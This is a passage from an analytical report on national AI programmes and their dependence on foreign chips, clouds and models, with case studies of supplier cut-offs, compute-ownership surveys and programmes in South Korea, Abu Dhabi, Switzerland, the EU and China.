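Neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions. An American company cut off an Indian customer because of a European measure, apparently to protect its business in Europe. A supplier may therefore yield to authorities in any large market it depends on, even if they have no jurisdiction over it. Nayara's experience is also the clearest case of a domestic substitute working, although email is much easier to replace than a frontier model.

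### Companies that cut off a customer by choice

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's cloud within days of the first article and planned to take it to Amazon.

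This case bears on the earlier argument that foreign suppliers restrain governments more than domestic ones do. Microsoft refused service to a state body on ethical grounds, without an instruction from its home government. But it acted only after journalists exposed the project, and the unit apparently had another American cloud company to go to. With a national cloud, the unit's surveillance would have continued without interruption, which counts for or against national systems depending on who is using them.

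A company can also cut off a competitor. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor sells a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. Its new owner, SpaceX, also owns xAI, one of OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI proposed ending access on 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days' notice.

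This dispute is a mild form of the foreclosure that worries competition authorities. Cursor's users could turn to Anthropic or Google, and several weeks is enough time for a software company to change its settings and test the results. Competition among a few developers protects customers quite well in such a dispute. A national model would have helped Cursor only if programmers had wanted to use it.

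### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Governments also have leverage as customers. Bove reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In March 2026, after talks over a new contract failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Officials usually reserve this label for companies with links to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive it publicly.

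Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington denied its request to suspend the designation. In the other case, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the designation. According to ABP Live, the injunction lets agencies and defence contractors keep using Anthropic's products during the litigation. The claims themselves remain undecided.

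Hegseth tried to deny Anthropic business. Bove describes the company as still heavily reliant on federal contracts, but its revenue was growing so fast that it could bear the loss better than most suppliers. The Pentagon could buy from other American developers. The case supports Forethought's view that contracts restrain a government more when it does not own the supplier, and it shows how a government may respond to such limits.

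| Case | What the customer lost, or stood to lose | Speed | Substitute | Would a national stack have kept working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Two models | Hours | Older Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 | Yes, with a weaker model |
| Chip controls on China, since 2022 | New chips | Gradual | Domestic and smuggled chips, foreign data centres | Yes, with slower growth |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Chips above a cap, never enforced | Four months' notice | Renting in uncapped countries | Yes, until it needed more chips |
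| Criminal court's prosecutor, 2025 | Email | Within three months of the sanctions | Swiss email provider | Yes, if its operator ignored the sanctions |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Email and office software | Days after the sanctions | Indian email provider | Yes |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Cloud storage and AI services | Seven weeks after press reports | Reportedly Amazon | Yes, surveillance included |
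| Cursor, 2026 | OpenAI's models | 76 days' notice | Models from other developers | Only with a competitive model |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Government business for Anthropic | After contract talks failed | Other American developers, for the Pentagon | Yes, with less power to refuse |

### Threats that leave no record

The cases above are a biased sample because a successful threat usually doesn't lead to a cut-off. If the customer agrees to what the supplier's government asks for, service continues and the public may never learn of the request. Known cases therefore come mostly from disputes in which somebody refused, went to court or talked to a journalist.

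The Fable 5 affair could have left much less of a record. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that Anthropic resisted. Had the company agreed, foreign users would have lost the same product, but the European Commission would have had no directive to protest against. OpenAI did comply with a request that month, limiting the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners approved by the administration. Outsiders know the reason because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed it.

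Britain had a similar experience a few months later. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, although comparable American bodies had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says British officials worried about a protectionist shift among American technology companies. The decision had appeared to be Anthropic's, but in October it emerged that Washington had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and others to keep their models from the institute. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the White House reversed this after lobbying by Narayan. A British national stack would not have solved the problem either, since the institute needs to examine models built by others.

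Counting cut-offs can give the wrong answer about whether national AI systems make countries less vulnerable. Suppose two countries each receive ten demands from a supplier's government. The first has no alternative, so it gives in nine times and loses service once. The second has a national system, so it gives in only four times and loses service six times. In the public record, the second country would look six times as vulnerable, even though it gave in less than half as often.

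However, a country with no recorded cut-offs may never have been threatened, and even a documented concession may have had causes other than coercion. The cases show that a government can remove a leading model from foreign users within hours, and that allies are not automatically exempt. They do not provide a reliable yearly probability of a cut-off, which the earlier break-even calculation for a European cloud requires. That calculation also assumed that a whole continent would lose all American services, whereas each of these cases involved a few products, a single organisation or a limit on new hardware.

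## Surveys of what national AI projects depend on

How well a national AI system would withstand a cut-off depends on which of its parts come from abroad. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu break "compute sovereignty" down into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries the accelerators' sellers come from. The answers can differ for a single data centre. One in Frankfurt that belongs to Microsoft and runs on Nvidia chips is on German territory, but its owner and chip seller are American. If a German company bought it, the chip seller would still be American.

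The first two levels determine which governments can claim authority over a data centre. The third matters most when the owner needs more chips or replacements. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the most relevant level depends on what a government wants, and that each choice has drawbacks. For example, attracting data centres makes the supply of compute more secure but uses more local energy, water and land. Even a country that passed at all three levels could depend on foreign factories, since Taiwan makes most of the chips that American vendors design.

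### A census of public clouds

Hawkins and colleagues applied these questions to nine cloud companies that together have about 70% of the global market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are Chinese, and the much smaller Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud are European. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the nine companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, interconnected data centres. Of these regions, 132 had AI accelerators, and they were spread across 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips good enough to train models, while the other nine had only chips suited to running trained ones. Brazil was the only country in South America with any of this compute, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

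The 132 regions are fairly spread out geographically, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China, 27 in the European Union and 57 elsewhere. Ownership is much more concentrated. GZERO Media reports 87 American, 39 Chinese and six European AI computing hubs. These also add up to 132, so the figures almost certainly come from this census. The United States hosts a fifth of the regions, but its companies run two-thirds of them, including at least 61 abroad. American or Chinese companies own at least 21 of the 27 regions in the EU.

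ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify as sovereign if domestic ownership is required. Fewer would qualify at the third level, because most of the chips are Nvidia's. American and Chinese cloud companies are developing their own accelerators, which gives those two countries some protection against problems at any one vendor.

The ownership result depends partly on which companies the census includes. All nine are American, Chinese or European, so Japan and India could not have qualified however many domestic clouds they had. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets. The census also covers only public clouds, which rent computing power to anyone, so it would not count a large supercomputer that a state built for its universities. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*,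 which describes the same method, lists government-funded facilities and private clusters as separate categories.

The method also records which types of chip a region offers but not how many. A newer version from the OECD collects the data automatically and for smaller areas, but it doesn't count chips either. It grades each area by the best chip available there, so a single type of training chip is enough for the top grade. Nvidia designed nine of the chips in that grade. The only Chinese one is Tencent's Zixiao C100, although the OECD has not yet added Huawei's cloud.

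Trade figures, which measure money rather than locations, also show American dominance. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues looked beyond the big public clouds. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, including data centres, supercomputers and national clouds. These projects are in 123 countries and have $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The researchers tried to identify each project's operator, defined as the company that runs the site or provides its cloud services. Companies that only supplied hardware or money did not count.

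| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run less than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value, because they tend to run the largest ones. Investment went to American-run but not Chinese-run projects in 26 countries, to Chinese-run but not American-run projects in eight, and to both only in Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

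The operator's nationality matters because it gives the operator's home government a basis for claiming jurisdiction. Export controls on chips mainly affect new shipments, but an operator can also act on chips already in place by recording who uses them, checking what customers say about their work, or enforcing rules. Richardson and colleagues think this may be the United States' second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after chip controls. They expect Washington will have to negotiate its claims with the host countries.

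To estimate how far the hook could reach, they start from a figure by the market analysts Synergy Research Group, who put 54% of the world's computing capacity on American soil. American companies operate 48% of the investment elsewhere, so the total is:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

With the 56% figure for AI projects, it comes to 80%. Richardson and colleagues call this a rough first estimate, and it adds a share of capacity to a share of investment that includes unbuilt projects. But Epoch AI, using different data, finds that the five American hyperscalers own 71% of AI compute, which is not far from 80%.

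The largest gap is that Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of projects, which account for 36% of the value. They suggest that some planned projects had not yet announced one. American companies have about 75% of the value with a known operator, so the 48% figure for their share of all value could be too low. Their share among the unidentified operators could be smaller, though, because the researchers began with a list of well-known cloud companies, which are easier to recognise in a press report than local firms. The gap is too small to change the main result for AI projects. Even if every unidentified operator were domestic, domestic companies would have 44% of the value, less than the American 56%.

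Richardson and colleagues also say that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment value, but this figure is less reliable than the other 53% in the study. It appears to be the sum of the American and Chinese shares, and most of the Chinese share is in China, where those companies are domestic. Chinese companies operate only about 1% of the value outside China, so the foreign share is closer to 49%.

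Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Large buyers get discounts and construction costs vary by country, so the same investment can buy different amounts of compute. Some planned capacity may never be built, since 12% of projects had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the recent growth in national AI projects.

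### The CNAS index of national projects

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has a more recent index of projects since 2023 that governments back with substantial public money and explicitly connect to national strategic interests. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) describes the August update, which lists 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Most are small and at an early stage, and 40% of the countries have only one project. India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan are among the few places with working programmes for compute, models and data.

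CNAS's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, classifies 59% of the projects as infrastructure, 32% as models and 9% as data. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a disclosed American partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects, down from 52% in the April edition. Over the same period, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%.

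New projects could explain most of this apparent growth in independence. CNAS added 41 projects in the first half of 2026, and about half of them disclosed no foreign partner. If 31% of the other 143 disclosed none, adding the new projects would raise the overall share to about 35% even if no older project had dropped a foreign supplier. New projects often haven't chosen their suppliers yet. For example, the index entry for a planned health supercomputer in Spain lists only Spanish and EU partners and gives its accelerators as "not specified".

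A project can also use foreign technology without naming the supplier as a partner. SK Telecom's consortium developed the language model A.X K1 with government funding and trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, but the index lists only Korean partners for it. Nvidia's 45% is therefore a minimum, because a project that doesn't disclose its chips counts as one without Nvidia. Richardson and colleagues counted only projects that disclosed their chips, and every AI project among them used American-designed GPUs. CNAS finds it hard to envision any compute project outside China being fully independent of American technology in the near term.

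Counting projects also does not show their size. A university cluster in Cape Town with a $4.2 million grant counts the same as a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi, which runs on Oracle's cloud service and Nvidia's chips. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals are uncertain because they combine money already spent with plans that governments have only announced.

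National AI projects can also depend on other countries for models. Of about 63 model projects, 25 disclose that they built on an existing model, and 14 of those used Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries, five of which use Alibaba's Qwen. A government that replaces Llama with Qwen depends on China instead of the United States, but it is no less dependent.

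Some countries avoid foreign base models by training their own from scratch. The index lists 21 such projects, a third of the total, though CNAS elsewhere puts the share at about 40%. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the values set during training), compared with 2.8 trillion in the Chinese model Kimi K3. CNAS considers all these models far behind the frontier but useful for some work, such as translating confidential documents in the Swiss canton of Ticino.

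### What the sellers of sovereignty keep

Whether a foreign partner can shut a project down depends on what it hands over under the contract. Meinhardt and colleagues compared the largest American suppliers' offerings and found three kinds of sovereign cloud, with progressively less supplier involvement. They also examined Nvidia's "AI factories", complete data centres built to a standard design, and OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments.

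| Product | What the buyer gains | What stays with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor-run cloud with extra controls | Limits on where data are stored and processed; in Microsoft's version, the encryption keys | Ownership, operation and exposure to American law |
| Partner-run cloud, such as S3NS or Bleu in France | Operation and administrators' access, through a local company | The underlying technology |
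| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Separation from the global network; staff who live in the EU | Full ownership, through German subsidiaries |
| Air-gapped cloud | Local staff and premises; service that can continue when disconnected | The underlying technology |
| Nvidia AI factory | A domestic data centre, often run by a telecoms company | Chip designs, much of the software and future supplies |
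| OpenAI for Countries | Adaptation to local languages and services; in some cases, local hosting | The model itself and the decision to continue |

Some of these controls are narrow. A customer of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep its encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke access at any time. This makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft, but Microsoft could still turn off the machines. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such commitments as an admission that the companies remain exposed to American law. A court challenge would also have to succeed quickly to help customers. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 the same evening it received its order.

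Partner-run clouds such as S3NS and Bleu, a joint venture of French companies that uses Microsoft's Azure technology, deal with the legal problem more directly. AWS has kept full ownership of its European cloud, which Meinhardt and colleagues consider narrower legal protection. Air-gapped clouds offer the most protection, but they report doubts about how isolated some of these clouds are. Many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a kill switch.

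Customers now want more control over sovereign cloud services than they used to. According to Lawfare, critics called earlier products "sovereignty washing", partly because the sellers promised to store data locally without making clear where they would process it. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many governments now want full control over how a cloud operates and who governs it, and that some also require majority local ownership. CSIS adds that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud.

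Nvidia and OpenAI both sell products for national AI projects, but the products are very different. Meinhardt and colleagues found Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries, where the buyer gets its own machines and can choose which models to run on them. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships, six of them only for education. Its partners can adapt the company's models but can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. They also depend on OpenAI's business plans. The company unilaterally shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain, so a country can lose planned capacity even if the US government doesn't order it.

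The products meet real needs. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many give local developers access to GPUs for the first time and that most offer practical ways to keep public records in the country. However, their evidence comes mostly from company announcements and press reports, and they did not test whether the controls work. Stanford's institute has also received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the brief's authors is a consultant to Google. The institute says no outside entity influences its findings, and the findings in this brief are not favorable to the donors.

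### Where the dependence goes

These surveys compare different projects and do not follow the same ministry or hospital as it moves from a foreign cloud to a national system, so the evidence that dependence shifts between layers is indirect, though fairly strong. In Richardson and colleagues' data, American companies operate 56% of AI projects outside the United States, measured by value. When owners, funders and hardware suppliers are also counted, American companies are involved in 93%. More than a third of the value is in projects that have no known American operator but involve an American company in another role.

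National systems reduce dependence most at the layers closest to the user. Data can stay in the country, a local company can run the data centre, and an open-weight model can run without its developer's servers. National systems still depend on chips, the software that runs on them and the foreign models that local developers adapt. Much of this dependence already existed, because a customer of Microsoft's cloud relies on Nvidia and TSMC through Microsoft. A government that builds its own data centre deals with the chip supplier directly.

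That can leave it in a weaker bargaining position, because the supply of accelerators is much more concentrated than the ownership of compute. Google and Amazon also have their own chips, so their cloud customers have an alternative to Nvidia that the owner of an Nvidia AI factory lacks. Meinhardt and colleagues note that some governments may prefer to let a hyperscaler negotiate with Nvidia for them.

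Export controls on chips take effect more slowly than the withdrawal of a cloud service, so a national data centre can give a country years of warning, even if it leaves the country with fewer suppliers to choose from. This benefit is smaller if the country needs the newest chips to keep up, or if the machines depend on software that the vendor can withdraw.

A few companies are trying to replace the chips as well. SiPearl in France and Mastiska in the United Arab Emirates are designing their own, but a designer without a factory needs a manufacturer, usually TSMC for the most advanced chips. Rapidus, backed by the Japanese government, is working to manufacture such chips in Japan. If it succeeds, Japan will depend less on Taiwan, but the most advanced production will still require lithography machines from ASML.

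## Case studies of national AI programmes

Surveys cover where national projects get their components, but not what a government can do with the finished system. That depends on who operates the system, how capable it is, and who could change it or shut it off. Programmes in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, the European Union and China differ on all three points, and on whether local users can choose another supplier.

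### South Korea's tournament

In June 2025, the South Korean government announced a competition to develop a foundation model that would not depend on a foreign laboratory. Fifteen groups applied and five were accepted, according to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis from a chip-industry newsletter. The government gives the teams computing power, data and money for recruitment. It judges their models about every six months and drops the weakest until two remain. The total budget is about $350 million, and the companies pay much of the remaining costs. For example, SK Telecom bought its own chips for its first entry, according to CNAS.

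Teams have to train their models from scratch, and the internet company Naver was eliminated under this rule in January 2026. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports the ministry's view that Naver had adapted existing foreign models. Kan and colleagues describe a narrower problem, which was that Naver had used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen. Encoders turn images and sound into a form the language model can process. Naver said it could replace them at any time. The ministry clarified the rule only after the teams had submitted their models.

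SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, shows how much foreign technology the rule still allows, and how far a national budget goes. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 519 billion parameters, of which only 33 billion are active for any one token. SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. The total is therefore:

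6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

SK Telecom's own plan gives a similar number. The company expected to run 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days at 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total. The chips ran more slowly than planned, so after several days the company increased the number of chips to 1,536.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That is 250 times as many as SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. A.X K1's training took 73 days, and at that pace SK Telecom would have needed about 50 years to match Grok 4's total. Even if the Grok 4 estimate were twice the true figure, the gap would still be more than a hundredfold.

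The difference in results is much smaller than the difference in compute. SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6. A.X K1 scored 89.8 on a mathematics competition, compared with 88.4 and 86.0. On a test of reasoning over long documents it scored only 36, while both Chinese models scored above 53. SK Telecom claims a distinctive advantage in Korean, but A.X K1 had the outright best score on only one of five tests of Korean knowledge.

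A.X K1's successor, A.X K2, took even less compute to train. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same number of active parameters and about 8.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula. Yet A.X K2 scored more than 30 percentage points higher than A.X K1 on some benchmarks, which SK Telecom attributes partly to better data. A country with little compute can therefore make a good deal of progress, although much of what SK Telecom used came from abroad. It trained A.X K2 on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, took more of its English web text from an Nvidia collection than from any other source, and adapted a method for handling long texts from DeepSeek.

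None of those suppliers can withdraw its contribution from the finished model. SK Telecom released A.X K1's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them, so a ministry with a copy could keep running the model even if SK Telecom left the business. The next model is more vulnerable to suppliers because it will need new chips. South Korea has some leverage over Nvidia, since SK Hynix, part of the same group as SK Telecom, is one of Nvidia's most important memory suppliers.

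### How the state picked its winners

Four teams remained by the second round, in August 2026, including Motif, a start-up that had replaced one of the eliminated companies. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts for 35 and user tests for 25. The ministry published the full scores after Motif asked for them, as Kim (2026) reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

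| Team | Artificial Analysis index | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35.0 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37.4 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47.4 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif, which has fewer than 30 employees, had by far the best model on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. But it came last and lost its state support because of the user tests. Without them, Motif would have had 51.7 points, just behind Upstage's 51.8, and LG would have been last with 50.1.

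The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public. Kan and colleagues note that the tests were not blind, and Motif argues that users may have favoured famous companies. Motif's model may also have been harder to use, or its developers may have focused too much on benchmarks. A blind test would have helped separate these explanations. Kan and colleagues also think the experts' criteria, which included future plans and wider economic effects, gave large companies an advantage.

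이 reports in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* that the best South Korean model was 19 points behind the world's best on the Artificial Analysis index in January and 16 points behind in August. This makes South Korea's progress look better than it is, because the August figure uses the model from Motif, the team that was eliminated. Upstage, the best of the three remaining teams, was about 26 points behind. The January and August scores also may not be fully comparable, because Artificial Analysis announced new criteria in June.

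The original target was about 95% of the performance of leading global models. Upstage's index score was 59% of the leader's, though the target may not refer to this index. The government now plans to start a separate programme for frontier models in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), about ten times the tournament's budget. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that, according to the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, the tournament's models are for industry and public services, while the frontier programme is meant to help with cybersecurity and unsolved scientific problems.

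Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that this division will last, because companies and public bodies would probably choose the frontier model if it succeeded. Korean users can also choose foreign models today, so a national model has to offer something foreign models don't.

Language may be one such advantage. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) claims that its model essentially matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a test of Korean office work, at less than a sixth of the size. If the company's own result holds, the smaller model would be cheaper for a Korean ministry to run on its own machines.

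### Abu Dhabi's American cloud

Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 has a budget of 13 billion dirhams ($3.54 billion), according to the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*. The strategy includes a sovereign AI cloud, the automation of all government processes and a single resource-management system. CNAS lists the full $3.54 billion as the cloud's budget, but if it had all been spent on the cloud's roughly 4,000 accelerators, each would have cost almost $900,000, many times the usual price.

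The cloud is still a substantial national system. Oracle (2025) announced that the cloud would use more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about eight times as many as SK Telecom needed for A.X K2. Oracle operates the service, and Core42, a local company in the G42 group, provides the underlying infrastructure. Nvidia names the consultancy Deloitte as a partner of the government department that uses the system.

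Abu Dhabi gains computing power on its own territory, and it can require that sensitive government data stay there and decide which public services use the cloud. But Oracle is an American company, which gives the US government a legal basis to assert jurisdiction, and American export controls apply to new chips. Abu Dhabi would also have difficulty running the cloud for long without Oracle's software and staff.

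Besides its project with Oracle, the UAE has an agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a cloud that can process more than 11 million digital interactions a day, according to the UAE Government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP*. If Oracle raised its prices or failed, some public services could move to Microsoft, but moving would not protect them from a US government order to both companies. Core42 is involved in both projects, so a problem at Core42 could affect both clouds at once.

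The cloud does not commit Abu Dhabi to one developer's model. CNAS lists another of the UAE's national projects as built on Alibaba's Qwen. With open-weight models, the UAE could run Chinese software on American hardware and avoid relying on either the United States or China for both. It would still need American consent for more hardware.

The argument that national AI systems shift concentrated control instead of reducing it applies to Abu Dhabi, which wants to automate every government process by 2027. Replacing Oracle, an American company, with a state company would reduce American leverage but also remove one of the few outside restraints on the government.

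### Apertus and confidential translation in Switzerland

Apertus is a publicly funded, fully open model developed by two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the national supercomputing centre. Its developers trained it from scratch, so it has no foreign base model, but the centre's Alps supercomputer uses Nvidia chips.

The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, although Apertus is generally well below the frontier. This use suits a modest model because the canton needs accurate translations and secrecy more than top mathematics scores.

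Ticino did not need a Swiss model to keep its documents secret. Llama Scout is also open-weight, so the canton could have run it on its own computers without sending documents to Meta. The advantages of Apertus are better translation, by this account, and training data and methods that outsiders can inspect. But Ticino had adapted Apertus to the task and may not have adapted Llama Scout. The difference in translation quality might have been smaller if Llama Scout had received the same extra training.

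Nobody abroad can shut down Ticino's copy of Apertus, and the canton can replace it with a better model if one appears. This gives Ticino more control over the service than Abu Dhabi has over its cloud, at a far lower cost. The Swiss programme achieves this by doing less, so Ticino would need other models for difficult programming or for finding software flaws. The universities will also need more imported chips to keep Apertus up to date.

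### The European Union's factories and DeepL's move to Amazon

The European Union is trying to expand computing capacity and change the rules for buying it. Its planned "gigafactories", very large sites for training AI, build on its network of public supercomputers. Chatham House puts the EU's investment in AI computing at €20 billion, about 5% of the $500 billion announced for the American Stargate project. The money is meant to help European companies compete in frontier models and applications.

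The Cloud and AI Development Act, which was still a proposal in August 2026, would add rules about who can supply cloud services. Tech Policy Press reports that it would bar non-European companies from running infrastructure for sensitive work, while the requirements for other work mostly concern where data are stored. The strictest rules would shield sensitive work from American and Chinese laws that apply to data held abroad. European customers would pay more and have access to fewer capabilities, at least at first.

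The Commission argues that Europe needs suppliers that foreign governments cannot command, and that European companies won't appear without computing power and customers. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, published the most detailed argument that this plan could backfire. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (2026), by Kaltheuner and Saari, begins with DeepL, a translation company in Cologne.

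In April 2026 DeepL told paying customers that it was starting a partnership with Amazon Web Services and would no longer process data only on its own machines. Until then it had seemed to have the independence that the EU wants, because it trained its own models at a data centre in Sweden and processed customers' texts on its own servers in Germany and Iceland. It had advertised this as a reason to trust it with private data.

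Kaltheuner and Saari think DeepL had little choice. Multinational customers want the same service everywhere, and live speech translation needs servers close to the speakers. Amazon has data centres around the world and a marketplace where companies can add DeepL to the cloud services they already buy. DeepL also planned to go public in 2026, and borrowing heavily for new data centres could have put off investors. These are their inferences about DeepL's motives, but they fit the company's business.

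DeepL's move also shows a weakness in a policy centred on training. A company trains a model occasionally, whereas it has to serve users every second, preferably from somewhere nearby. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that European governments could pay to train models that then run on American clouds. They see three ways in which public building could increase dependence:

- If governments promote AI in general, many customers will want the best closed models, and the developers of those models sell them mainly through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Even the "sovereign" OpenAI service that SAP sells in Germany runs on Microsoft's cloud.
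- If governments build sites for training, the resulting models still need somewhere to run, and the American companies have the largest networks.
- If governments build capacity for serving users, they may need American AI companies to fill it, because few European customers are large enough.

European cloud companies can't offer most closed models, so they depend on open-weight ones. The largest of these need expensive chips, which sit idle when there are too few customers. An American cloud company can use spare chips for its own services. When Kaltheuner and Saari checked the catalogues in June 2026, the largest model offered by the German company IONOS was Llama 3.1 405B, which had been among the best in mid-2024. France's Scaleway offered a model that had been close to the frontier in late 2025.

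The argument that European clouds struggle to keep customers is convincing, but DeepL is weak evidence that building data centres with public money makes the problem worse. DeepL paid for its own data centres and moved some of its service to Amazon for commercial reasons, before any gigafactory could have influenced the decision. It also kept its models and could take them to another cloud, which a customer of a closed American model can't do.

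Public training sites could make Europe less dependent on foreign providers, even if most of the models trained there normally run on Amazon's machines. In an emergency, European operators could move the most important services to available local capacity, provided they had spare machines and had practised the move. This would be more likely to work if European customers accepted open-weight models, because European clouds can host those without a competitor's permission.

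### China's domestic suppliers

China has replaced foreign models much more completely than foreign chips. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, but users have many domestic models to choose from. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced AI. Chinese models trail the best closed models by about half a year in cyber capabilities, but this matters little for most ordinary work.

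Chinese developers also supply other countries' national programmes. Some projects use Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a closed base model. A closed base model gives its supplier more leverage than an open-weight one, because the customer may not be able to change or update the model without the supplier's help.

China has Huawei and other domestic chip designers, but its AI companies still rent machines abroad and buy smuggled ones, probably because Chinese chips are not good enough or too scarce. Access to the rented machines is easier to cut off than access to chips already in China.

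The companies have considerable power of their own. They design and sell the models, compete for users and set the licence terms. Kan and colleagues report that any business earning more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3. A developer can therefore keep some control over large commercial users even when it releases a model's weights.

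The Chinese state can command all these companies. The National Intelligence Law requires them to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. According to Chatham House, China's one-party state controls its technology companies more tightly than the United States does, which helps it spread AI through the economy. Local governments offer AI specialists free housing and other subsidies, and students can earn extra credits for contributing to open-source AI.

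The division of power is clearest when a company and the government disagree. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court and won an injunction. A Chinese developer could not rely on independent courts in such a dispute. Users in China can choose among several companies, but this competition limits prices much better than it limits state power, because all the companies answer to the same government.

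| Programme | Who pays and who operates | Chips and base models | Capability | Who could change or stop it | Choice for local users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | State and companies; companies operate | Nvidia chips; models trained from scratch | Close to some open-weight models, behind the frontier | The state can end support; nobody can recall released models | Domestic and foreign models |
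| Abu Dhabi cloud | Government pays; Oracle operates | Nvidia chips; no single base model | Over 4,000 modern chips | The government, Oracle and the United States | Mainly Oracle or Microsoft for government work |
| Switzerland | Public money; universities develop, Ticino runs its own version | Nvidia chips; model trained from scratch | Below the frontier, useful for translation | Ticino, for its own version | Domestic and foreign models |
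| European Union | Public and private money; many operators | Mostly Nvidia chips; various models | No finished gigafactory to judge | Operators and the governments that can command them | Wide, but the Act would limit it for sensitive work |
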